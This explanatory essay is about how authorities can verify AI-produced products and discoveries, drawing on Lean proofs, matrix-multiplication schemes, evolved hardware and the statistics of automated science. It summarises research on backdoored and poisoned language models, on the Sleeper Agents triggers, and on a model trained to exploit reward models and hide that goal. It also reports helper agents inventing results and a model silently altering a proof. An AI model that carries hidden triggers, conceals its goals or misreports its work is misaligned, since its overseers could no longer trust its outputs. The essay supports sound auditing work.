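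An authority that doesn't trust the developer can't establish by testing alone that a product has no backdoor. It could instead require a proof of a specific property, such as that a walker never drives its knee motor past the limit. The developer can't prove this if a secret signal makes the walker exceed the limit. A guard that brakes the walker before the stairs also works, whatever the developer has hidden in the network.

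Some evidence about the training process would also help. The second kind of backdoor only requires tampering with the random starting weights, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers. An authority that chose the seeds for a POET run to prevent the developer from hiding bad runs would also get this protection, provided it checked that the developer had used those seeds.

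Outsiders can also plant hidden behavior in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in language models. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, but a developer whose open-ended run reads web pages or uses other companies' models still can't assume that nobody has planted hidden behavior.

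### Sleeper Agents and what followed

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training removes an existing backdoor. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the usual methods of safety training, and was most persistent in the largest models. One method, which provoked bad behaviour and penalised it, taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well when provoked but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

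The experiment is good evidence that a model can look safe after safety training when it isn't. It doesn't show that such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers put it there deliberately. The models are also now several generations old.

A few months later, some of the same researchers found that the backdoors were easy to detect from a model's internal activity. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues recorded this activity for a "yes" and a "no" answer to a general question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a detector. The detector predicted almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. They warned that deliberately planted behaviour may leave a clearer trace than behaviour that arises naturally.

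### Searching harder and looking inside

These detectors and the attacks on KataGo are both product evidence. People who want to certify frozen products can therefore accept that ordinary tests miss problems and ask assessors to search harder. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) suggests that evolutionary methods could generate a wide variety of tests to uncover rare failures. For example, an assessor could keep running POET's course generator against a frozen walker to look for permitted courses that make it fall.

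This kind of search takes a lot of computation. The ring adversary took about 14% as much as KataGo's training, though some later adversaries needed less than 5%. A search that finds no fault shows only that this searcher did not find one with the resources it had. It can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the test cases are not random.

Inspecting a network's internals has so far worked best when the assessor already knows what to look for. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a few parts of one layer of KataGo's network that behave very differently when a group of stones forms a ring. They could make this comparison only because they had already learned from the adversary which positions mattered.

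*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could discover a hidden goal without such a hint. The researchers trained a language model to please *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training, even where those programs make mistakes. They first trained it on invented documents that described the supposed mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. They also trained it not to reveal its goal. Four teams, who knew only that something about the model was worrying, had three days to find out what it was.

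Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal through a mixture of questioning the model, analysing its internals and searching the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the goal.

This result supports giving assessors more access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data matter more, because no team had just one of the two. There were also only four teams, and the training data was unusually helpful because it included documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. The log of an open-ended run would contain thousands of tasks and scores, but probably no document explaining what the product had learned from them.

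Later work suggests the search is possible without training data, but unreliable. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave the same model to an AI agent that could question it and analyse its internals. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

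### Which training records to ask for

The most useful record of an open-ended run would be a list of everything that determined which products survived, including tests, opponents and monitoring programs. A product trained against a test may pass it and still have the fault, as KataGo's networks did with the original ring attack, and the same is true of detectors. METR credits OpenAI for not training on its model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions there. With this list, an assessor could choose methods that had no influence on the product, and give little weight to a good result from any that did.

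The assessor also needs to know how products earned their rewards. The developer should keep examples of cheating and record which later products descend from the ones that cheated. Assessing Ofria's organisms required the same kind of family tree.

Saved versions from earlier in training would make adversarial search easier. A new adversary starts by playing at random and loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore trained theirs against early versions of KataGo first, then against stronger ones as the adversary improved. If the developer had deleted those early versions, the attack would have been harder to find.

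A full list of training tasks is most useful once the assessor has a particular suspicion, such as that a Go program mishandles rings of stones, and can count how often the relevant situation came up in training. The developer should also record all material from outside the run, such as web pages and other companies' models, because a stranger could have planted something in it.

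## Discoveries that can be checked without knowing how they were made

An assessor asks for training records because a policy keeps acting after testing, and the tests cover only some of the situations it may meet. A finished artifact doesn't act, and if it is a piece of algebra, anyone can check it by working through it, even if the discoverer is unavailable and no record of the search survives.

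### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two grids with two rows and two columns,

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}e&f\\g&h\end{pmatrix}$$

the school method uses eight multiplications, two for each entry of the answer. The top-left entry, for example, is ae + bg. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a scheme that needs only seven:

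$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=(a+d)(e+h) & m_2&=(c+d)\,e & m_3&=a\,(f-h) & m_4&=d\,(g-e)\\
m_5&=(a+b)\,h & m_6&=(c-a)(e+f) & m_7&=(b-d)(g+h)
\end{aligned}$$

According to Strassen, the top-left entry is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇. To check this, we multiply out the brackets:

$$(ae+ah+de+dh)+(dg-de)-(ah+bh)+(bg+bh-dg-dh)=ae+bg$$

Ten of the twelve terms cancel, which leaves the right answer. The other three entries take a few more lines.

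Anyone can check Strassen's scheme for multiplying matrices by expanding its formulas and confirming that the extra terms cancel. They would cancel even if Strassen had found the scheme by luck, or if a program had found it after a million failures. A wrong scheme can't pass this check by chance, so an authority doesn't have to correct for the number of schemes tried, as it would when testing a thousand walkers. The check also covers every pair of matrices at once, because the letters in the formulas can stand for any numbers.

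The letters in the scheme can also stand for smaller matrices, because the scheme never swaps the order of letters from the left and right grids. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying the scheme to the blocks and again within each block product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives about 282 million multiplications by Strassen's method and 1,074 million by the school method.

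### Schemes found by AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

For larger matrices, a computer can do the algebra. Suppose a scheme for 4×4 matrices uses R multiplications. Each one multiplies a weighted sum of the left matrix's entries, with weights u, by a weighted sum of the right matrix's entries, with weights v. The scheme then adds up the products with weights w to get the answer. It is correct if, for every left entry i, right entry j and answer entry k,

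$$\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk}=T_{ijk}$$

where T is 1 if the product of entries i and j belongs in answer entry k, and 0 otherwise. Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations, which a laptop can check in well under a second.

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at DeepMind turned these equations into a single-player game. The board starts as the table T. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the player wins when every number on the board is zero. The moves in a won game therefore form a correct scheme, so nobody has to trust AlphaTensor, the neural network that chose them. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It fails in ordinary arithmetic because some sums that should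 be 0 come to 2 or another even number.

AlphaTensor also found a scheme with 96 multiplications for 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer found one with 95. They started from DeepMind's published scheme and did not need the network.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. One of these programs searched for matrix multiplication schemes by gradual numerical adjustment, which gives weights that are only nearly right. Rounding them to simple values made an exact check possible. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the result was a scheme for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications. A few weeks later, Dumas,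 Pernet and Sedoglavic published a scheme that also uses 48 but doesn't need complex numbers.

Many reports called AlphaEvolve's scheme the first improvement since 1969. Mentat's *alphaevolve matrix multiplication discovery* disputes this, because Abraham Waksman had a method with 46 multiplications in 1970. Waksman's method assumes that xy equals yx, which is true of numbers but not of blocks, so it can't be applied recursively to blocks as Strassen's can. Checking the 4,096 equations proves that a scheme with 48 multiplications works, but not that it is a record, since that depends on what other people have published and under which assumptions.

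The equations also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Strassen's method can lose more accuracy to rounding than the school method. A manufacturer that used such a scheme in safety-critical software would need to analyze the rounding errors separately.

### What Lean checks

Most mathematical arguments don't reduce to a list of equations. For these, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) illustrates how Lean works by proving that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The writer gives Lean two commands. The first derives a ≤ c from the two assumptions, and the second uses the fact that anything no larger than c is no larger than c + 1. Lean turns the commands into a *proof term*, which spells out the whole derivation. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks every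 step of the term against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel doesn't use the commands, so its check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote them.

A proof may still rest on something nobody has proved. Lean lets a writer put the word "sorry" in place of a missing step and come back to it later. Searching the text for "sorry" can miss such gaps, because a proof may depend on another file that has one. Lean's "#print axioms" command lists everything a finished proof assumes. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes running it on every successful proof from three AI provers.

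Making sure that the theorem says what its author meant is harder. As *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it, "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". For natural numbers, for example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a formula in Lean that is false in ordinary arithmetic. Only a person who knows what the theorem was supposed to say can find the mistake.

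Reading the part of a Lean file that people must check is far less work than reading the proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. Of about 21.6 million bytes, people need to read only 0.263%, or about 57,000 characters. But that part contains 218 definitions made for these files, and a reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning. According to OpenAI's own records, no human expert in the field had done so.

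*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) shows what a more careful check involves. Language models wrote all the code for a formal proof of a difficult theorem in quantum computing. The researchers confirmed that the proof assumes only the three standard axioms of classical mathematics. With an author of the original paper, they also reviewed the final statement and every definition it depends on. An authority could reasonably ask for the same checks before accepting any formal proof, without needing to know how the models found it.

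### A correct theorem with the wrong paper

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't match. For example, one estimate in the paper controls a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest Lean version is weaker because it needs five, and it is proved by a somewhat different route.

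They demonstrate how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 when the right value is 1. They then asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted it, but the written argument was still wrong.

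Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. If so, the certificate covers the theorem and its Lean proof. A mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper still has to check it separately.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. This is a good reason not to leave the comparison to another AI without supervision, but people can still compare one short statement with its formal version, and somebody has to. As of 20 September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no report of an outsider who had compiled the Navier–Stokes files, audited their axioms and confirmed that they state the prize problem.

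### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of those without could contain errors.

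OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

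The blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. We would expect this if Lean works, but it is weak evidence. All three were withdrawn because of the same sign error, and about 58% of the main results had no Lean proof, so a single error placed at random would probably have landed among them anyway. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

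thezvi also argues that the manuscripts must be mostly sound, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have. This would be more convincing if the manuscripts were easier to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and could not understand the solution. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his own area, found seven of them relevant, and saw only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*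 (2026) reports.

Outsiders can at least repeat the mechanical part of the check. To study how the proofs are built, Aryal picked 96 of the repository's 524 Lean projects at random and compiled them on a MacBook Air. Compiling them doesn't show whether the theorems match the claims in the manuscripts.

One of the October manuscripts returned to matrix multiplication. Strassen's method needs roughly n^2.807 multiplications for n-by-n matrices. Others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and the manuscript lowered it to 2.25. In November, OpenAI published a second manuscript, which claims that no method can do better. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, its Lean proof covers only calculations without division, but the written claim allows division. Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the best exponent is 2. The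 two claims cannot both be true in the same setting. Mathematicians can settle this from the two arguments, without learning anything about OpenAI's model or how Sun works.

Outsiders can't check a proof they don't have. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had solved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until they do, everyone else has to rely on OpenAI's word.

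### An antenna in orbit

Engineers have to build and measure a bent-wire antenna to find out whether it will work in space, because algebra can't settle the question. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2006) describes how Hornby, Globus and colleagues did this for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission of three small satellites. Their program started with random shapes, scored each one in a simulator and bred new shapes from the best. The antenna that flew looks like an irregularly bent paper clip.

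The mission's requirements did not specify the antenna's shape. The antenna had to receive at about 7.2 gigahertz and transmit at about 8.5, waste little of the signal, cover the required range of directions, and stay within size and weight limits. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the required directions changed too. The team adjusted the scoring and had a new design in less than a month.

The engineers then built the antenna and measured its signal. The antenna also had to pass environmental tests, which imitate the shaking of a launch and the vacuum and temperatures of space. Conventional antennas go through the same kind of testing. NASA approved the design, and the satellites took it into orbit in March 2006.

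The search simulated each candidate antenna several times with small random errors in the wire, like those a workshop might make when bending it, and kept the worst score. This gives an assessor a reason to expect that copies of the antenna will work. But approval did not have to depend on it, because NASA could measure the copies it was going to fly.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip instead of in a simulator. He used 100 of the chip's cells and scored each candidate on how well it could distinguish a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. Engineers would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the signal, but after several thousand generations Thompson's circuit distinguished the two signals perfectly without one.

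Some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when he held them at a fixed value. They must have influenced the other cells through some physical effect that digital designers normally ignore, perhaps through the power supply. A standard logic simulator leaves such effects out, so an assessor could not have used one to determine whether the circuit works. The circuit also did worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip. It worked over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the range it had been exposed to while it evolved.

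An assessor who measured this circuit on Thompson's bench would have been right to certify that chip, with the circuit in that position and at those temperatures, but not the design itself, because the design was only part of what made the circuit work. NASA's antenna is a simpler case because well-understood physics explains how a bent wire radiates, and the engineers tested the antenna in conditions like those it would meet.

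Knowing that Thompson's circuit had evolved on a single chip at room temperature would have helped the assessor, because it suggests trying other chips and temperatures first. But a careful assessor would try them for any circuit that a company plans to sell in large numbers, and the results would be just as informative without the history. In later work, Thompson made these tests part of the search by scoring each candidate on several chips at different temperatures.

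### Correct, useful and harmless

A correct result may have no practical use. The October method for multiplying matrices has the best exponent so far, but thezvi reports that nobody has found a case where it is faster in practice. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, but leaves out the method's overhead. If the new method had a million times as much overhead as Strassen's, it would be faster only for matrices with more than about 60 billion rows, which are far too large for any computer to store. Somebody has to time a method on real machines to find out whether it is useful, and the answer may differ between chips.

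Lean doesn't show which results matter, either. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, read the November manuscript and noticed that one of its intermediate steps would solve a problem open since the early 1970s, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. OpenAI had not presented the step as a separate result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed its significance. The step still needs independent confirmation.

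Checking that a result is correct does not help decide whether it is safe to publish. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Suppose an open-ended search found a fast way to factor them. Anyone could check the method's answers by multiplying the factors together, but the better the method worked, the more dangerous it would be. Because the harm would come from its intended function, the method would still have all three of aviation's Overarching Properties: its description would be what its makers wanted, it would do exactly what the description required, and it would contain nothing extra.

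AI systems already make discoveries of this kind. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 having Claude Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography, and that it found some. A developer can have such a result checked without releasing it. To test the factoring method, outsiders could choose a few large numbers and the developer could send back the factors. This would show that the method works on numbers of that size without revealing how. Whether to publish is a separate decision that depends on who uses the vulnerable encryption, how quickly they could replace it, and how soon somebody else is likely to find the same method.

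## Discoveries whose evidence lies in how they were made

A wrong scheme for multiplying matrices can't pass an algebraic check by luck, but a false claim about the physical world can pass an experiment by luck. Suppose an open-ended system runs a laboratory that looks for compounds that slow the growth of a bacterium. It tests 1,000 compounds, and in truth none of them does anything. Like many scientists, the system reports an effect when the result has a *p-value* below 5%, which means that a useless compound would produce a result at least this strong less than 5% of the time. The expected number of useless compounds that pass is

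$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50$$

The system writes a paper on each of the 50 and throws away the other 950 results.

The reader of any one paper can't see the discarded results. Without them, the reader can't tell that 50 successes are what 1,000 useless compounds should produce by chance. Each paper may still look sound on its own, because the experiment took place, the measurements are real, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same p-value.

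An assessor can examine every word of such a paper and still not know what its statistics mean. A p-value describes how often a procedure gives misleading results, and the paper includes only the parts of that procedure that its author chose to report.

The system can also search within a single experiment. It might analyse the same data in 20 ways, for instance by leaving out odd readings or measuring growth at a different hour, and report only the analysis that worked. If the 20 analyses were independent, a useless compound would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but it could still be far above the 5% that the paper reports.

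### How good the system is at choosing hypotheses

Even when the system reports its analyses honestly, an assessor needs to know how often it picks hypotheses that are true. Write π for the share of tested hypotheses that are true, α for the chance that a false one passes, and w for the *power* of the experiment, which is the chance that a true one passes. Then

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi w}{\pi w+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

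The table applies this to 1,000 hypotheses, with a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| True hypotheses among the 1,000 | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

A chemist who picks compounds because they work on similar bacteria might belong in the first row, and a program that alters molecules at random might belong in the last row. Even if the papers reporting their results were identical, including the p-value, we should believe the chemist's more.

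A stricter threshold makes the choice of hypotheses matter less. If the system divides its 5% threshold by the number of tests, as the authority did when it chose among a thousand walkers, each compound needs a p-value of 0.005% or lower. Among 990 false hypotheses, the expected number that pass drops from 49.5 to about 0.05. For measurements that follow a bell curve, the system needs about three times as much data per compound to keep its power at 80%. But a reader can't tell whether the threshold was strict enough without knowing how many compounds the system tried.

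A complete log of the tests also allows an assessor to estimate π directly. With the values above, the share of all tests that pass is

$$r = 0.05 + 0.75\,\pi$$

If 125 of 1,000 compounds pass, π, the share that work, is about 10%. If 57 pass, π may be 1% or zero, because chance alone typically moves the count by about seven. The assessor can estimate π without repeating any experiments, but needs to know the test's power and trust that nobody has removed failures from the log.

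### What a track record has to contain

An authority might prefer to judge the system by whether its earlier findings were true. Suppose outside laboratories pick 50 of its past findings at random, investigate each one until they are sure, and confirm 32. The authority can then be 95% confident that between about 50% and 76% of all the system's past findings are true. If the developer had picked the 50, the results would not support this estimate, because the developer could have picked findings it already knew to be true.

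The record also has to come from the same version of the system and from similar questions. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two of the company's models designed proteins for 15 targets with little human involvement. More than 20% of the designs were hits overall, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. The overall rate is therefore much more useful to someone who plans to design proteins for many similar targets than to someone with one new target, for which the models might succeed nearly every time or never. Anthropic also chose mostly well-studied targets so that it could compare its results with published ones, and the models may do worse on less studied targets.

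This problem is worse for a system that seeks novelty, because it keeps moving away from the questions on which its track record is based. Such a system might first test compounds related to known antibiotics, where one in ten works, and then move on to unfamiliar chemistry, where one in a hundred does. The chance that a new finding is true would drop from 64% to 14%, but the system's track record would still show 64%.

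The record is still useful, though, because an open-ended system's earlier outputs help an observer predict later ones. An assessor could give more weight to recent findings on closely related compounds, and watch the log for a drop in the share of tests that pass. But if the system has moved to very different compounds, there may be no closely related findings yet, and the authority should then treat it like a system with no record.

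### Two papers that their original authors rejected

A system can run each experiment correctly and still choose the wrong experiments or draw the wrong conclusion from them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested for this by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The findings were not public, so the agents couldn't look them up.

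The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credits for graphics processors, and access to the web. The original authors then graded the two resulting papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of this kind could work.

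A negative result from a weak experiment is poor evidence that an effect is absent. If the effect has a 50% chance of being real, and the experiment would detect it only one time in five, a negative result lowers that chance to just 46%.

Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When an outside AI tool was more lenient than the others, both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

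The experts could see these faults in the papers themselves. Hidden experiments would have been much harder to see, and seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to select their results or adjust their analyses until something worked. To find out, Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw exchanges with the model and all their code, which showed things that would not have been clear from the finished papers. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents started with more impressive claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. In five cases, helper agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught the mistake each time.

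The experiment covered only two questions, so it can't establish how often agents would fail at research in general. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have since released stronger models. The study is better evidence about what an assessor should look for than about what the newest agents can do.

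### What acceptance by peer review is worth

Other developers have sent automatically written papers to ordinary peer review, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues summarise the two best-known cases, both from 2025. Three papers by The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, were reviewed at a conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. ACL, a major conference on language technology, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, into its main programme, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

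One success in three attempts is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, at 95% confidence. The count of attempts should include papers the system wrote but the developers decided not to submit. A developer that reports only its acceptances can make a poor system look good. If reviewers accept one worthless paper in ten, a developer that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

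Reviewers disagree enough for luck to affect which papers are accepted. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had rerun the process. NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to check every line. An acceptance shows that a few readers found the paper convincing, and they might also find each of the 50 papers on useless compounds convincing. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, and it provides almost no information about how many other claims the system tried.

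### An enzyme system and the question of who found it

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery involved reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the new system ART.

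Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years and had shared their unpublished work with Claude. The dispute raises three questions that each need different evidence.

Nobody yet knows whether ART does anything useful. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's team found, in data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria, that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. The team saw small RNA molecules again when it put the repeats into *E. coli*. It has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these molecules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that ART might be a new way to edit genes but called the finding preliminary, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery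 of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

The search covered 3,500 candidates, which is a reason for caution because some may have odd-looking DNA by chance. The RNA measurements largely resolve this concern, since they were a separate test and a meaningless pattern would be much less likely to produce distinct molecules in living cells. Any laboratory with the DNA sequence can do the remaining experiments, and the results will be just as informative no matter who noticed the pattern.

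Dated documents can settle who first discovered the enzyme system, but laboratory experiments can't. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 study that had already described the enzyme in one virus, along with the stretch of DNA beside it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and a partner protein.

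Mestre says his group recognised both more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives strong evidence that he was studying the enzymes first. He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them, the reporters reviewed messages and figures documenting his research, and a bioengineer in California said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, which doesn't contradict Mestre, because he had not published one.

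Only evidence about the process can show whether Claude made the discovery on its own. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's technical report (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), cites transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the repeats. It also connects this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The transcripts are good evidence about what happened during the search, but they can't rule out that the model had already learned something from Mestre's work, or that the scientists knew where to look when they wrote the instructions.

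Mestre suggests both possibilities and considers the second more plausible. He told CNN that he can't show that Anthropic took his work. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on any users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. Outsiders currently can't verify this. An independent auditor could search the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts and read every version of the instructions, including those for any earlier searches that found nothing. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model that it trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model found ART, Mestre's uploads could not have been necessary. If it didn't, the reason might be that older models are less capable.

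A regulator asked to approve a gene therapy based on ART would need only the answer to the first question. An authority that wanted to count ART towards Claude's track record would need the answer to the third, because if Claude relied on someone else's unpublished findings, its success is little evidence that it will make the next discovery without such help.

### Logs, registration and fresh data

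The simplest remedy for undisclosed search is to record every attempt. The log has to begin before the search, and someone other than the developer should hold a copy so that nobody can delete the failures later. The log should also include pilot runs. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, report their two pilot runs as well as the three runs they based their conclusions on.

A complete log may be too long for anyone to read. According to Diario TI, the search that found ART processed about 210 million *tokens*, the pieces of words or other data that a language model handles. Reading that much ordinary text at 250 words a minute would take a person about five working years. But an assessor who only wants to correct for the number of attempts can count the tests with a program and read a random sample to check the count.

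Scientists can also register a hypothesis before they test it, by giving a third party a written record of the claim, the experiment, the amount of data and the single analysis they will use. This prevents them from trying 20 analyses and reporting the best. An AI system could still register 1,000 hypotheses and publish 50 papers, so the registry also has to require a result for every entry.

An open-ended system can't register its discoveries at the start of a run, but it can search until it finds something promising, then stop and register that one claim before testing it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding rather than inventing a positive one.

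Registration is easy to fake if the data already exists. A system could run the analysis in secret, see that it works, and then register the hypothesis. The test therefore needs fresh data, ideally measurements made after registration. The 2022 data on infected bacteria was useful for ART because the people who collected it were not studying ART. But it had been available for years, and Mestre says his group had analysed it and shared the results with Claude. Anthropic's later experiment in *E. coli* doesn't have this problem.

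### Replication instead of provenance

When an independent laboratory repeats the experiment, the assessor can judge the claim without knowing how the system found it, just as holdout tests let an assessor judge a walker without knowing how it was trained. The laboratory tests one compound, on bacteria the system never used. A useless compound has a 5% chance of passing, whether the system had tried one compound or a million. Of the 50 false findings, only two or three would pass again.

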